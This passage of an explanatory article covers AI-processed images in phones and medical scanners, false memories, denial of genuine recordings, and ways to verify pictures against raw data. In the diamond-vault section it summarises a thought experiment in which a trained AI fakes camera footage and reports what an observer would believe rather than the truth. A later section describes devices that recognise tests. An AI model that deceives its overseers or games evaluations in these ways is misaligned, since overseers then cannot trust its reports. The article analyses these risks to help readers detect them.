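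Warnings and careful reading may help a little. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) gave 432 people an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and studied how an AI-generated report affected what they remembered. The same team's conference presentation, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?*, describes two safeguards, one of them active reviewing, that gave only partial protection.

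A phone's assistant could add to the effect by asking questions about a picture. The MIT Media Lab describes an experiment in which people watched footage of an armed robbery and some then answered a chatbot's misleading questions, including one about where the robbers had parked their car, although there was no car. About a third of those people remembered the robbers arriving by car, and the false memory was still there a week later.

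Cutting an event from a recording can fail to hide it, because people fill gaps themselves. *Not Another Text Benchmark* (2026) describes an older experiment in which researchers cut the moment of contact from a video, such as a foot meeting a ball. Viewers often said they had seen the contact if the rest of the footage implied it, and less often if the next scene was unrelated. If someone removed a shove from a recording but left the fall, viewers might therefore remember a shove anyway. Smoke over a distant hill is easier to hide, because the hill looks complete without it.

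### Altering what a headset wearer sees

In these memory experiments, people first saw an accurate version or lived through the real events. If a camera changes what people see the first time, they have no accurate memory to check the false one against. Mixed-reality headsets, which add computer-generated images to the wearer's view of their surroundings, come closer to this situation.

For *Exploring User Reactions and Mental Models Towards Perceptual Manipulation Attacks in Mixed Reality*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2023) tested 21 people in person. Participants did simple tasks in a headset while the researchers interfered with what they saw or heard, or with their awareness of their surroundings. The interference affected their performance, and some effects carried over to tasks without interference. Participants invented ways to defend themselves, but these sometimes backfired.

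This is fairly good evidence that an altered view can change what people do, but the sample was small and the tasks were artificial. The study did not test whether a wearer would later swear to something that never happened. Pataranutaporn and colleagues cite research in which people confused experiences in virtual reality with real ones, which makes such false testimony plausible. A headset maker could combine both effects by altering the live view and saving a matching recording.

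### The diamond in the vault

A person or organisation can produce a false picture without intending to deceive anyone. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, illustrates this with a thought experiment. An AI system guards a diamond by controlling the machinery of the vault that holds it, and the owners check on the diamond through a camera. They train the system to choose actions that end with the camera showing the diamond in its place.

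A system guarding a diamond can succeed by stopping thieves, or by letting them take the diamond and putting a picture of it in front of the camera. The owners see the same footage either way, so they reward both equally. If the second method is easier, training may favour it, even though nobody asked for a fake and the system has no particular goal of fooling anyone.

The owners might ask the system whether the diamond is still there. To predict what the camera will show, its internal model may have to keep track of the diamond, so in some sense it may hold the answer. The difficulty is in training it to give that answer. The owners can only mark answers right or wrong in cases where they know what happened, and two quite different strategies would pass:

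- Report what the internal model represents about the diamond.
- Work out what a person watching the footage would conclude, and say that.

Both strategies give the same answers whenever the footage is accurate. If a thief has taken the diamond and left a picture, the first answers "no" and the second answers "yes". The training examples include no case like this that the owners could mark correctly, so they don't favour the honest strategy.

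More cameras would help, but a capable enough system might learn to fool them all. Christiano and colleagues deliberately look for the worst case. They consider many ways to train a system to answer honestly and, for each one, describe a situation in which it could fail. In practice, guarding a diamond may be easier than deceiving every camera, and an imperfect method might work most of the time. But their argument shows that the owners can't establish either of these from the footage.

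A camera company faces a much milder version of this problem if it trains its software on which pictures customers prefer. Customers like skies that look good, and few check them against the real sky. If the company let an AI system adjust the settings to reduce complaints, and pictures with less smoke drew fewer complaints, the system might start removing smoke from pictures of hills without anyone having decided that it should.

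### What gets in the way

Someone who hides a real event must also hide or explain its other effects. Smoke from a fire drifts into other towns, sets off air-quality monitors and sends people to hospital with breathing trouble. A satellite, or a passing motorist with a different brand of phone, may record the plume. At Natanz, the centrifuges broke despite the false readings, and international inspectors noticed that Iran was replacing an unusual number of them.

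Beaman said that people start to question a memory once it has been altered past a certain point. Axios' *Deepfakes and false memories* (2019) quotes advice that judging a memory requires independent corroboration. For the resident near the fire, that means asking someone who looked at the hills without a phone, or at least with a different one.

Employees may also talk. Suppose each person who knows about a secret setting has a 2% chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others. If 50 people know, the chance that at least one reveals it that year is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If five people know, it is about 10%. If an AI system made the change itself, there could be almost no one who knew, which would remove one of the better safeguards.

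These limits make a large, lasting deception hard to maintain. They are much less effective against a small change that affects a few people for a day, particularly a change to something that leaves no physical trace, such as who stood at the back of a crowd.

There is no well-documented public case of a device maker secretly changing its cameras or microphones to mislead people about an event. Samsung's moon pictures and YouTube's processing were both poorly disclosed, but the apparent aim was to make pictures look better. The absence of a known case is somewhat reassuring because hobbyists test popular phones in great detail, but their tests are not suited to finding an omission limited to one place and a short time.

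Volkswagen's diesel cars show that a large manufacturer can hide such behaviour for years. Software in about 11 million vehicles turned the pollution controls fully on when it recognised the conditions of an official emissions test, then weakened them on the road. Researchers exposed the problem by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving with equipment that neither the company nor its software controlled. The deception concerned exhaust rather than pictures, but it also relied on software that behaved differently in chosen situations.

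### Dismissing true recordings

People who want to deny a true recording can point to the possibility of AI processing without altering the recording themselves. During Kyle Rittenhouse's murder trial in Wisconsin in 2021, prosecutors wanted to enlarge drone video on an iPad. The defence objected that Apple's software used artificial intelligence to add things that might not be there. The judge gave the prosecution only a short break to find an expert who could show otherwise, and the prosecution showed the video without that enlargement. Ordinary enlargement probably would not have added anything important, but nobody in the room could demonstrate this.

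The objection was reasonable in general, since some devices do invent detail, but it was weak as a claim about that iPad because it rested on no specific step that could have produced the disputed shape. A Pixel owner who says the zoom invented the writing on a distant sign has a much better case than one who says the same about a large sign photographed across the street. This difference is harder to judge when the maker won't say what its software does, because an honest witness can't easily rule out a false detail and a liar can suggest one wherever he likes.

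In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested such denials in survey experiments about real political scandals with more than 15,000 American adults. When politicians falsely called the reports misinformation, their support rose among people who had read about the scandal, but generally not among those who had watched a video of it. They ran the surveys before realistic AI video became common, so false denials of video may work better now.

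In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026) asked 87 people to judge whether clips were real or AI-generated. They recognised 64% of the real clips and took the other 36% for AI-generated. The researchers describe a consistent bias towards assuming that clips are synthetic, but their own figures make this doubtful. Viewers identified 79%, 49% and 43% of the clips from three equally common AI methods, or 57% on average. They therefore took 43% of the AI clips for real, a slightly higher error rate than for the real clips.

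Judging by the same figures, a viewer's impression is weak evidence that a clip is real. Viewers judged real clips to be real 64% of the time and AI clips 43% of the time, a ratio of only about 1.5. If a clip has a 50% chance of being real, one viewer's judgment that it is real raises that chance to only about 60%.

Doubt can spread from altered pictures to the recordings they came from. Evangelos Kanoulas, an AI professor at the University of Amsterdam, told AFP's fact-checkers in the article Dawn carried that people "start doubting authentic images as well". The sharpened still of Alex Pretti gives anyone who dislikes the genuine videos an excuse to call them AI too. The excuse works if enough people decide they can't tell whether the videos are real, even if they aren't convinced the videos are fake.

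## Testing a processed picture against its data

Viewers are poor at telling real clips from generated ones, but they can sometimes test a picture they doubt. The most informative tests need the raw data and the forward model, which outsiders rarely have. Other tests need only the model or the device.

### Putting the picture back through the forward model

The simplest test checks whether the scene in the picture could have produced the readings. The tester runs the picture through the forward model and compares the predicted readings with the real ones. If they differ by more than the noise, the picture or the forward model is wrong.

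In the four-pixel MRI row from earlier, the scanner's readings were 20, −4 and 0. An even grey picture, (5, 5, 5, 5), fails because its first pixel minus its third is 0 instead of −4. But (4, 4, 8, 4) and (2, 6, 6, 6) both pass. Splitting each row into the part the readings determine and the part in the null space shows why:

(4, 4, 8, 4) = (3, 5, 7, 5) + (1, −1, 1, −1)

(2, 6, 6, 6) = (3, 5, 7, 5) − (1, −1, 1, −1)

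The forward model turns the last part into zeros, so the size of that part doesn't affect the test result. In *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, a review of 263 studies, Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026) point out that this common check is least trustworthy at high acceleration, when the null space is largest.

Software can also make any picture pass a test against its data. *Measured-Subspace Consistency* (2026) describes a final step that replaces the measured part of an MRI picture with the scanner's data and leaves the null-space part, which the scanner did not measure, unchanged. A perfect score after this step is not evidence that the unmeasured part is accurate.

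A tester could examine the null-space part separately, since it contains whatever the prior supplied. None of the studies in Mai and colleagues' review did so. *DM4CT* (2026) does this for CT and finds that some diffusion methods put much more into the null space than others. A picture with a smaller null-space part is not always more accurate. The row (3, 5, 7, 5) has no null-space part, and it is wrong whichever of the two scenes is real. Measuring how much of the null-space part is false requires the true picture, as *CHEM* (2025) notes, and nobody has that outside a laboratory.

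Quite different pictures can fit the same data about equally well, as an experiment with a fusion reactor shows. Nam and Seo (2026), in *Diffusion prior for KSTAR equilibrium reconstruction under sensor dropout*, mapped the electric current inside the hot gas of KSTAR, a South Korean reactor. The map has 4,089 cells, but the 124 magnetic sensor channels can distinguish only 75 independent patterns in it. The researchers switched off up to 90% of the channels and made maps with a diffusion model and with LIUQE, a standard program that uses a hand-written prior. Both fitted the remaining channels about equally well, but with 90% switched off, LIUQE's maps typically differed from the reference by about 12%, and the diffusion model's by 3% to 4%. The reference was LIUQE's own map from all the channels, and the diffusion model had learned from such maps, so this doesn't establish which method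 is closer to the real current.

The test also depends on an accurate forward model. Shangguan and Goyal (2026) explain in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling with Uncertain Forward Models* that if software treats an estimated blur or detector response as exact, errors in the estimate end up in the picture. The picture can then pass a test that uses the same wrong estimate. Their method allows for the uncertainty and improved results on six kinds of problem, including CT and MRI. A tester who made the same allowance would have to accept more pictures as consistent with the data, because an imperfect estimate could explain more of the mismatch.

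### Pasting in a detail

A doctor usually has a narrower question, such as whether the software could have missed a cyst in one particular place. Iagaru and colleagues designed a test for such questions, the method behind their altered satellite images of damaged buildings. It works as follows:

1. Check that the reconstruction looks realistic and fits the readings.
2. Take a cyst from another patient's scan, move it to the place in question and work out the change that would put it there.
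3. Project this change onto the null space, which keeps only the part that would not alter the readings.
4. Add that part to the reconstruction and blend its edges.
5. Judge whether the result still looks like a real scan, and whether it still shows a cyst.

If the cyst survives the projection, the readings can't rule it out. If the projection smears the cyst, a real one like it would have left a trace in the readings, and software that fitted them could not have missed it. To test whether the software invented something, the doctor instead pastes ordinary tissue over it. Blending in the pasted patch disturbs the readings slightly, and this disturbance must be no larger than the noise.

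Iagaru and colleagues tried this on brain scans with eightfold acceleration. In separate scans they added blood vessels, removed some, replaced the fluid-filled space in the middle of the brain and added a cyst of the pineal gland. All four altered scans looked realistic. The researchers then calculated the readings each would have produced and gave them to a standard reconstruction network. None of the changes appeared in its pictures, so if a patient had had that cyst, the network's picture would not have shown it.

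By contrast, part of a mass from another patient's scan would have shown up in the readings, and what was left after projection looked very different from the original mass. The network therefore could not have invented that mass while still fitting the readings. The researchers could not decide whether the altered scan looked realistic. If it did, the network had missed a potentially important abnormality.

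The danger in hospitals is probably smaller than these results suggest. The researchers combined the scanner's coils into one for simplicity, which discarded measurements, and eightfold acceleration is well beyond ordinary practice. But a better network would not have solved the problem, because the readings with and without the cyst were almost the same.

The method needs a known forward model that is linear, meaning that the readings of two scenes added together are the sum of their separate readings. It also tests only the alternatives someone thinks to try. Suppose a tester checks whether the bright spot in (4, 4, 8, 4) could be false by trying to replace the 8 with a 4. The projected change is (−1, 1, −1, 1), which gives (3, 5, 7, 5). The spot is fainter but still there. This doesn't prove that the spot is real, because (2, 6, 6, 6) also fits the readings, and its third pixel is no brighter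 than its neighbours.

### Running the model many times

A tester who has the model but can't do these calculations can run it repeatedly on the same readings, if the model works partly at random. *Generative Spectrum Cartography* (2025), which reconstructs maps of radio signals, describes the usual procedure. The software changes only the random numbers between runs, then calculates the average and spread of the results at each point. A large spread marks places where the measurements provide little information.

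The spread can be a good guide to error. In *Generative Diffusion Priors for 3D Mapping of the Dark Universe* (2026), it had a 0.92 correlation with the actual error. In *Conditional Diffusion Posterior Alignment for Sparse-View CT Reconstruction* (2026), which tested CT scans of walnuts, it explained 46.2% of the variation in error. That is useful for deciding which areas to check again, but the paper warns that hallucinations are still possible.

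Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than it seems, because every run uses the same prior. The number-plate model that displays an 8 whatever the camera recorded would display it on every run. Mai and colleagues describe the same problem in medical imaging, where a prior strong enough to remove a lesion will remove it with confidence, so the runs can differ least where the image is wrong.

Even an ideal model needs many runs to reveal an unlikely possibility. If the readings leave a 1% chance of a tumour, there is an 82% chance that none of 20 runs will show it. It takes about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

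In *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?*, Burns and Fridovich-Keil (2026) examined a shortcut used by popular diffusion methods. At each step, the software should consider every finished picture that the current noisy one could become. That would take too long, so it uses only their average or a simple bell-shaped spread around it. They found that this shortcut can make the range of answers too narrow or too wide, give answers the wrong weight, and produce scenes that the readings rule out.

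### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods correct ranges that are too narrow by using cases whose answers are known. Suppose a developer has 99 scans of tumours whose true widths surgeons later measured. She calculates the size of the model's error on each scan, sorts the errors and finds that the 90th smallest is 3 millimetres. The software then reports each new width as its estimate plus or minus 3 millimetres. If the next patient comes from the same population, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being 3 millimetres or less. This works however bad the model is, although a bad model's range will be too wide to be useful.

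The 90% guarantee is an average over patients, so the range can be less reliable for some of them. If 50 of 1,000 patients had a rare tumour, the range could be wrong for all 50 and right for the other 950, and it would still be right 95% of the time, above the guaranteed 90%. The guarantee also does not carry over to a new scanner, or to a hospital whose patients differ from the original 99.

Some versions instead guarantee that a certain share of the pixels, such as 90%, will fall within their stated ranges. In a scan of 320 by 320 pixels, 10,240 of the 102,400 pixels could still fall outside, more than enough to contain a small lesion.

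In an MRI example in *QUTCC* (2025), two calibrated methods both produced a feature that did not exist and marked that area as highly uncertain. A radiologist who saw the uncertainty map would have had a reason to check, but one example can't show how often the warning appears.

### Test scenes with known contents

Someone who has only the device can test it on a scene whose contents she already knows. Granstedt and colleagues recommend testing medical software on a task, such as detecting a lesion, rather than relying on anecdotes about how well it works, and the same approach suits a phone.

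A good test scene contains something the model can't predict, such as a random code on a card. A shop sign that reads BAKERY is a poor choice because a model may complete the word from three blurred letters. The tester can make two versions of the card that are identical except that one has a 3 where the other has an 8. One person tosses a coin to choose a card and photographs it from across a park, and another reads the picture without knowing which card was used. If they do this ten times and the pictures carry no information about that character, the reader has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right. The tester can also leave out something expected, such as one window in a regular row, and see whether the phone adds it back. The blurred-moon experiment worked in much this way.

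The test is worth repeating from farther away or in worse light until the phone fails. A phone that shows a grey smear at 80 metres is safer to use as a check than one that shows a crisp but wrong 8, even if both have the same error rate.

Tests of medical imaging software often leave out the details that matter most. Mai and colleagues found that the studies they reviewed named eleven public datasets, none designed to cover sudden strokes or bleeding in the brain. Tests on scans without a fresh stroke can't measure how often the software erases one.

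The loss would barely change average scores anyway. A small stroke of 100 cubic millimetres takes up about one part in 14,000 of a brain. Even if the squared error there were 100 times that of the rest, the average would rise by only about 0.7%. That is 0.03 decibels in the usual units, and researchers typically report scores to the nearest 0.01. *Mixed Poisson diffusion models and application to posterior sampling* (2026) reports a related problem in a comparison of PET methods, where one established method matched or beat the paper's own on several general scores but made larger errors inside lesions.

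### A second sensor

A second sensor helps if it can detect the doubtful detail and its errors differ from the first sensor's. Choosing a different brand does not guarantee either. In the four-pixel row, a second device that measured the first two pixels together and the last two together would read 8 and 12 for both possible scenes. It would agree perfectly with the first device but would not show which scene was real. A device that measured only the third pixel would distinguish them, reading 8 for one scene and 6 for the other.

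A cheap camera with a long lens is a better check on a phone's 100x zoom than another phone with a similar small lens. To check for smoke behind a town, an air-quality monitor may be better than either. When several people process the same readings separately, as the black-hole imaging teams did, they can expose a mistake in one method, but they can't supply a missing measurement.

### Who can run these tests

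Ordinary people can't run the forward model on their phone, but they can learn the camera's limits before they need to rely on it. They can photograph distant signs, walk up to read them, and note the distance at which the letters in the pictures start to differ from the real ones. When something important happens, they can take pictures from several places and at lower zoom, and ask somebody with a different make of phone to do the same. Moving closer is better than any of these, if it is safe.

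A newsroom can ask for the original file and look for footage from other angles. If the dispute is over whether someone held a gun, for example, it can also buy the same model of phone, install the same software version and photograph a similar scene with and without a gun. If a gun appears in both photographs, the disputed picture is not evidence that there was one. If both photographs are accurate, they support the disputed picture, but only as far as the staged scene resembles the real one in distance, light and movement. Few newsrooms could run this test before a deadline, so it suits investigations better than breaking news.

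According to Mai and colleagues, an MRI scanner's raw data typically never leaves the machine, so outsiders can't audit the reconstruction a hospital uses. Regulators could make access to that data a condition of approval. In their guidance, American, Canadian and British regulators already ask makers to test on data that is independent of the training data and representative of the intended patients. But neither that guidance nor the European Union's rules on AI and medical devices specify a measure of image quality. Mai and colleagues suggest that researchers take the easy step of stating, next to each average score, how much that score would change if the software erased the smallest lesion it is claimed to preserve. Regulators could also require this, which would at least stop people from citing the average as evidence about small lesions.

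### Devices that recognise a test

Any test of a finished device assumes that the device behaves as it does in ordinary use. Volkswagen's diesel cars violated this assumption by detecting emissions tests and lowering their emissions during them. A camera could similarly recognize a test from the standard patterns on test charts, the steady lighting of a laboratory or the visible pixel grid of a monitor. A phone could also use its location and the logged-in account. Even without any intent to cheat, engineers who tune a camera on the same charts that reviewers use will tend to produce one that does unusually well on them.

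Testers can make a test harder to detect by buying devices in ordinary shops, using ordinary accounts and photographing real streets after changing one detail. They should repeat the tests after updates and keep some scenes secret from the maker. With access to the raw data, they could also save readings from everyday use and later run them through a separate copy of the software to check whether the device had processed them the same way.

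Random testing finds common faults but often misses rare ones. If a phone altered one ordinary scene in 10,000, 1,000 random tests would have less than a 10% chance of including an altered scene.

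## Keeping the raw data

Random tests can easily miss a rare fault, but someone with the raw data behind a disputed picture can test that picture directly. This works only if the device saved the data and nobody has deleted it. It also depends on what the file contains, because camera makers use the word "raw" for files with very different amounts of processing.

### Degrees of raw

A dedicated camera's raw file is usually the least processed sensor data a user can get. It holds the mosaic of single-colour readings, usually with only small corrections, but some cameras alter the readings more. Astronomy photographers found that several Sony cameras filtered long exposures before saving the raw file. The filter was meant to remove stray bright pixels, but it also erased faint stars, which look much the same, and no software could recover them from the file.

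Apple's ProRAW format, introduced in 2020, is further from the sensor's original data. Apple describes it as standard raw information combined with the iPhone's image processing, which can include Night mode and other features that merge frames. The Library of Congress' *Apple ProRAW*, a guide for archivists, explains that before saving the file, the phone fills in the missing colours and uses machine learning to adjust texture, detail and noise. The guide concludes that ProRAW is "technically not a RAW file" and notes that the format has little or no technical documentation.

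| File | What the device has already done | What a later checker can redo |
|---|---|---|
| Camera raw | Small corrections, such as for dead pixels | Nearly all the processing |
| Apple ProRAW | Merged frames, filled in colours, applied a learned model | White balance, brightness and contrast |
| Ordinary photo | All of the above, plus final colours and compression | Very little |

ProRAW would have helped with photos of the orange sky of 2020, because the owner can change the white balance afterwards. It is much less useful in a dispute about whether the phone added a detail that wasn't in the scene, since the learned model has already changed the texture and the separate frames are gone.

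A large file can still contain processed data. A 12-megapixel ProRAW file, for example, takes up about 25 MB, more than the unprocessed readings of a 12-megapixel sensor would.

### A learned model inside the sensor

With some new sensors, even a camera's raw file may come from a learned model. Sony's announcement of the LYTIA 901, reprinted in *Sony enters the 200MP race* (2025), describes a phone sensor with about 200 million pixels and an on-chip circuit that runs such a model.

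The sensor's colour filters are arranged in blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, with one colour per block. For an ordinary photograph, the sensor combines each block into one reading, which produces a 12.5-megapixel picture, according to Android Authority's *Watch out, Samsung* (2025). When the user zooms in, the sensor treats the pixels separately, and the chip has to convert the blocks into the usual mosaic, where the colour changes from one pixel to the next. On this sensor, a learned model does the conversion, which is called remosaicing.

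The model has to supply five of every eight colour values before ordinary demosaicing begins. In the usual mosaic, a quarter of the positions are red, half are green and a quarter are blue. A red or blue block therefore has the right colour at only 4 of its 16 positions, and a green block at 8. In a group of one red, one blue and two green blocks, 24 of the 64 positions are right, and the chip has to estimate the other 40 from readings elsewhere.

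Sony promotes the model as better at reproducing "fine patterns and letters". The sensor has the least colour information for strokes narrower than a block.

Sony's announcement does not state whether a phone can get the readings from before this step. PetaPixel's *Sony’s New 200MP Sensor Promises Nearly 17 Stops of Dynamic Range* (2025) reports that the sensor can shoot up to ten full-resolution raw images a second, but these could come from before or after remosaicing. If they come from after it, a zoomed "raw" file from such a phone has no raw-data path, and nobody can create one later. An unzoomed picture would be safer evidence, because combining 16 readings needs only a fixed rule. The question already matters in practice, because vivo chose the sensor for its X300 Ultra, as Android Authority's *This Ultra phone is the first to use Sony's brand-new 200MP camera* (2026) reported in March.

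An earlier Sony sensor, the IMX500, can run a model on the chip and output only the result, without an image. Sony (2020) designed it for places such as shops, where the result might be the number of people who came in. This protects privacy because the images never leave the sensor, but if a shopkeeper and her landlord disagree about the number of visitors, they have no images to check. The IMX500 can also output raw readings and ordinary images, so whoever installs it decides what it outputs. Saving a few short clips at random each week would reduce privacy somewhat but provide a way to check the count.

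### What storage costs

A sensor with 12 million pixels and 14 bits per reading produces

12,000,000 × 14 / 8 = 21,000,000 bytes

or 21 MB for each frame. An ordinary compressed photograph takes up a little over 2 MB, judging by a statement from Apple, quoted in Tinrocket's *What is a RAW photo, and what is ProRAW format?*, that ProRAW files are 10 to 12 times larger. Lux's *Understanding ProRAW*, by a maker of camera apps, explains where some of the difference goes. Editing software may use 64 bits per pixel, or 96 MB for this picture. Halving the precision brings that down to 48 MB, and discarding most of the colour information brings it down to 24 MB, all before the final compression.

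Someone who takes 2,000 photographs a year would need 42 GB to keep one raw frame of each, or 420 GB if the phone merges ten frames per photograph and keeps them all. Phones could instead delete raw frames after 30 days, which would reduce the storage needed to about 3.5 GB for single frames or 35 GB for bursts. The raw frames would still be available for many disputes, since people often start arguing about a picture soon after it appears.

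Video is much harder to keep. At 4K resolution, with 12 bits per reading and 30 frames a second, the sensor produces

3,840 × 2,160 × 12 × 30 / 8 ≈ 373 million bytes a second

or 1.34 TB an hour. A phone with 256 GB of free space would be full in under 12 minutes. An ordinary compressed 4K recording takes up roughly 10 GB an hour, less than a hundredth as much. Lossless compression, which discards nothing, would make the raw video smaller but would not come close to closing that gap.

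### What people keep now

Phones normally keep the finished photograph and delete the frames that went into it. The Library of Congress notes that even ProRAW was off by default when Apple released it. Google's Pixel phones also keep the partly processed picture from before the diffusion step. The owner decides how long to keep these files.

News photographers can save raw files, but the agency that publishes a picture may never receive one. The Baron's *Reuters bans raw photo formats* (2015) quotes a message in which a Reuters editor told freelancers to send only pictures their cameras had saved as JPEGs. They could still shoot raw files at the same time, and the message set no period for keeping them.

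Hospitals keep finished scans for years, often because the law requires it. Mai and colleagues report that an MRI scanner's raw data typically never leaves the machine. CT scanners tend to keep their raw data only until they need the disk space, which can be within days or weeks. If a patient questions a scan a year later, usually only the finished images remain.

Cost is a weaker excuse for discarding raw data from MRI than from video. Suppose a scan has a grid of 320 by 320 readings, 20 coils and 8 bytes per reading. One slice takes up 16.4 MB, about 80 times as much as the finished image at 2 bytes per pixel. With 30 slices in each of six sequences, an examination takes up about 3 GB. A scanner that handles 20 patients a day would fill 21.5 TB in a year, the same as 16 hours of raw 4K video. A hospital could probably afford to store that much, but it would also need the manufacturer's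 help to read the files.

Satellite operators do better at keeping raw data. The Sentinel-2 programme archives its detectors' readings long-term and normally gives the public the corrected Levels 1C and 2A. If engineers find a calibration mistake, they can reprocess years of old images. An outsider who suspects such a mistake still depends on the programme for the lowest levels of data. A commercial operator may have equally good archives but can refuse to release them, as the restrictions during the Iran war showed.

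### Four ways to keep evidence

Device makers have cheaper choices than storing every reading. The table compares them for an hour of 4K video.

| What the device stores | Approximate size | What a checker can establish later |
|---|---|---|
| All the raw data | 1.34 TB | Whether a detail in any frame depends on the processing |
| A random 1% of raw frames | 13 GB | How often the processing changes things, and what it did to the saved frames |
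| A second video made by fixed processing | 10 GB | Where the learned version differs from the fixed one |
| A fingerprint of each raw frame | 3.5 MB | Whether raw data that someone produces later is unaltered |

With all the raw data and a description of the sensor, a checker can run the forward-model and pasted-detail tests and reconstruct the scene with different software. Keeping all the data also reduces privacy, because it preserves bystanders whom the owner cropped out of the image.

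Physicists at CMS check their trigger by keeping a random sample of the raw data. This is nearly useless for a single disputed photograph, because a 1% sample has a 99% chance of missing it. It works better for video. A ten-second event fills 300 frames at 30 frames per second, and the chance that a 1% sample misses all of them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The device has to choose the frames in a way its processing software can't predict. If it saved every hundredth frame, malicious software could leave those frames alone and alter the rest.

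A parallel picture is the easiest for ordinary people to use, because they can compare the two versions side by side without special software. In the number-plate example, the learned picture shows a crisp 8 and the fixed one shows a smudge that could be a 3. The investigator still can't tell which digit it was, but can see that the camera didn't record it clearly. However, the device saves only one fixed version. If the rule turned an orange sky grey, both pictures could be wrong in the same way, and a compressed file can't be corrected much.

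A fingerprint, which computer scientists call a cryptographic hash, is a short number calculated from a file. A common kind takes up 32 bytes whatever the size of the file. Changing a single reading changes the number, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches. If a photographer publishes the fingerprint on the day of the event and hands over the raw file two years later, a checker can confirm that she hasn't altered it since. But the fingerprint doesn't contain the picture, so it isn't evidence of the scene if the raw file is lost. A device that stores only fingerprints therefore depends on somebody else to keep the data.

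For still photographs, keeping the raw frames for a limited time seems best, because they take up a manageable amount of storage and allow the most extensive checks. For video, a second version made by fixed processing plus a random sample of raw frames would take up a little over twice as much space as the ordinary recording. That seems reasonable for a police body camera, but few people would want it for family videos.

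### Raw data still need software

Since nobody can read raw data by eye, a sceptic could say that keeping it merely replaces the camera maker's software with someone else's.

Unlike the camera's software, though, the replacement can be open to inspection. Programs such as darktable and RawTherapee publish their code, so anyone can read the rules. If both sides in a dispute run the same version with the same settings, they should get the same picture. They can then change one setting at a time to see which features of the picture depend on it. Experts might still disagree about how orange a sky should be, since that depends on the white balance, but they are much less likely to disagree about whether a man was holding a gun, since no reasonable white balance setting would change that.

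This works only with the neural-network tools switched off. Several popular raw editors now offer neural networks that remove noise or enlarge the picture, and a picture processed this way is no longer a fixed view of the data. Open programs also need a description of how the sensor arranges its readings, which manufacturers often don't publish for their own raw formats.

When an MRI scan skips readings, a fixed program may produce a noisy or overlapping image that doctors wouldn't want to use for diagnosis. That image is still useful to compare with the neural network's, because the difference shows how much of the clear picture came from the network.

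### Contests and newsrooms

Photography contests have long checked pictures against original files. World Press Photo's *Why manipulation matters* dates its general requirement for these files to 2014. According to TIME's *World Press Photo Finds Fewer Manipulated Entries in This Year's Photojournalism Contest*, the contest disqualified 20% of the entries in its final round for manipulation or heavy processing in 2015, and 16% in 2016. The entrants were professionals who knew that analysts would see their originals, so the temptation to improve a picture is evidently strong.

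For the 2026 contest, World Press Photo's *Verification process* accepts a raw file or, failing that, a series of at least seven camera JPEGs: the entry, three frames from before it and three from after. Phone users must email an unedited series directly from the phone, and film photographers send scans and a contact sheet. Two independent analysts compare the originals with the entry, and anyone who can't supply the files is eliminated. The series is a clever substitute for raw data because a forger would have to make seven pictures that are consistent with one another.

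An original file can also clear a photographer. In 2013, critics claimed that Paul Hansen had assembled his winning World Press photograph from several pictures. Popular Photography's *Experts Confirm “Integrity” of 2013 World Press Photo Award Winner* reports that one expert, Eduard de Kam, compared the photograph with the raw file and found that Hansen had lightened some areas and darkened others. The experts concluded that it was genuine.

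These checks are less effective for phones. World Press Photo's *2026 Contest Judging Procedures* bans AI enlargement and any tool that introduces new information, and allows phone pictures only in standard mode, without portrait or HDR effects. But a phone can run a learned model even in standard mode. Comparing the entry with the phone's file shows only what the photographer changed afterwards, so it can't reveal false detail the phone added. Seven frames from the same phone may not help either, since one model could introduce the same error in all of them.

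Wildlife contests have similar rules. The Natural History Museum's *Enter the competition*, for a recent Wildlife Photographer of the Year, refuses files in DNG, an openly documented raw format, unless the camera produces them or the original raw file is embedded. The museum says it can't otherwise check what adjustments the photographer made. Open documentation makes DNG attractive for long-term storage, because the files may be easier to open in thirty years, but a photographer who converts her files and deletes the originals may find it harder to use them as proof.

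In 2015, Reuters took the opposite approach from the contests and banned raw photos. Engadget's *Reuters bans RAW photos in questionable bid for authenticity* (2015) lists Reuters's reasons as speed and a concern that raw files let photographers manipulate pictures too much. The IEEE Signal Processing Society pointed out that forensic researchers usually disagree about manipulation, because uncompressed images make it easier to detect.

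The two positions are compatible if the newsroom publishes the camera's JPEG and the photographer keeps the raw file for checking. If the photographer doesn't keep the raw file, Reuters' rule only moves the processing choices from the photographer to the camera. That was fairly safe with the professional cameras of 2015, whose processing was mostly fixed. But on a phone that runs learned models, the "original" JPEG may be the most heavily altered version of the picture that anyone sees.

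### Glass, film and the naked eye

An optical viewfinder shows the photographer the scene through glass, without a sensor or screen. Most new cameras have replaced it with a small electronic display that shows the camera's processed version. A photographer who used an optical viewfinder can say what she saw independently of what the camera saved. Binoculars also give a direct view of something distant, such as smoke, and an ordinary pair magnifies it eight or ten times without a model removing the haze.

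Film records light through a chemical process that responds the same way to every scene. Daylight film has, in effect, a fixed white balance, so under the 2020 smoke it would have kept the sky orange, perhaps more orange than people remembered. The negative is also a physical original that a software update can't alter. But film is slow and can't provide a live view, and most people now see it as scans, and scanners have their own software. A forger can also photograph a generated picture on film, so a genuine negative doesn't prove that the scene was real.

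A person who only looked has the weakest record, since memory fades and later pictures can change it. She may be reliable about whether there was a fire and very bad at recalling a number plate, which is roughly the reverse of a good raw file. But her errors are largely unrelated to the camera's, and in the earlier example one such witness added more than any number of extra phones. She is most useful if she writes down what she saw before looking at anyone's photographs. World Nature Photography Awards' *The photography competition for planet Earth* makes some use of witness testimony by reserving the right to request field notes and a written account of how a picture came about, as well as the raw file.

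## Signing and labelling pictures at capture

Most people who see a photograph get neither the raw file nor the photographer's notes, but the picture can come with a provenance record. This is signed data, usually stored in the picture's own file, that lists which device made the picture and what software did to it.

The main standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose steering committee includes Google. Companies usually call the records Content Credentials.

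### How a record works

C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) describes the parts of a record. On a camera, they fit together as follows:
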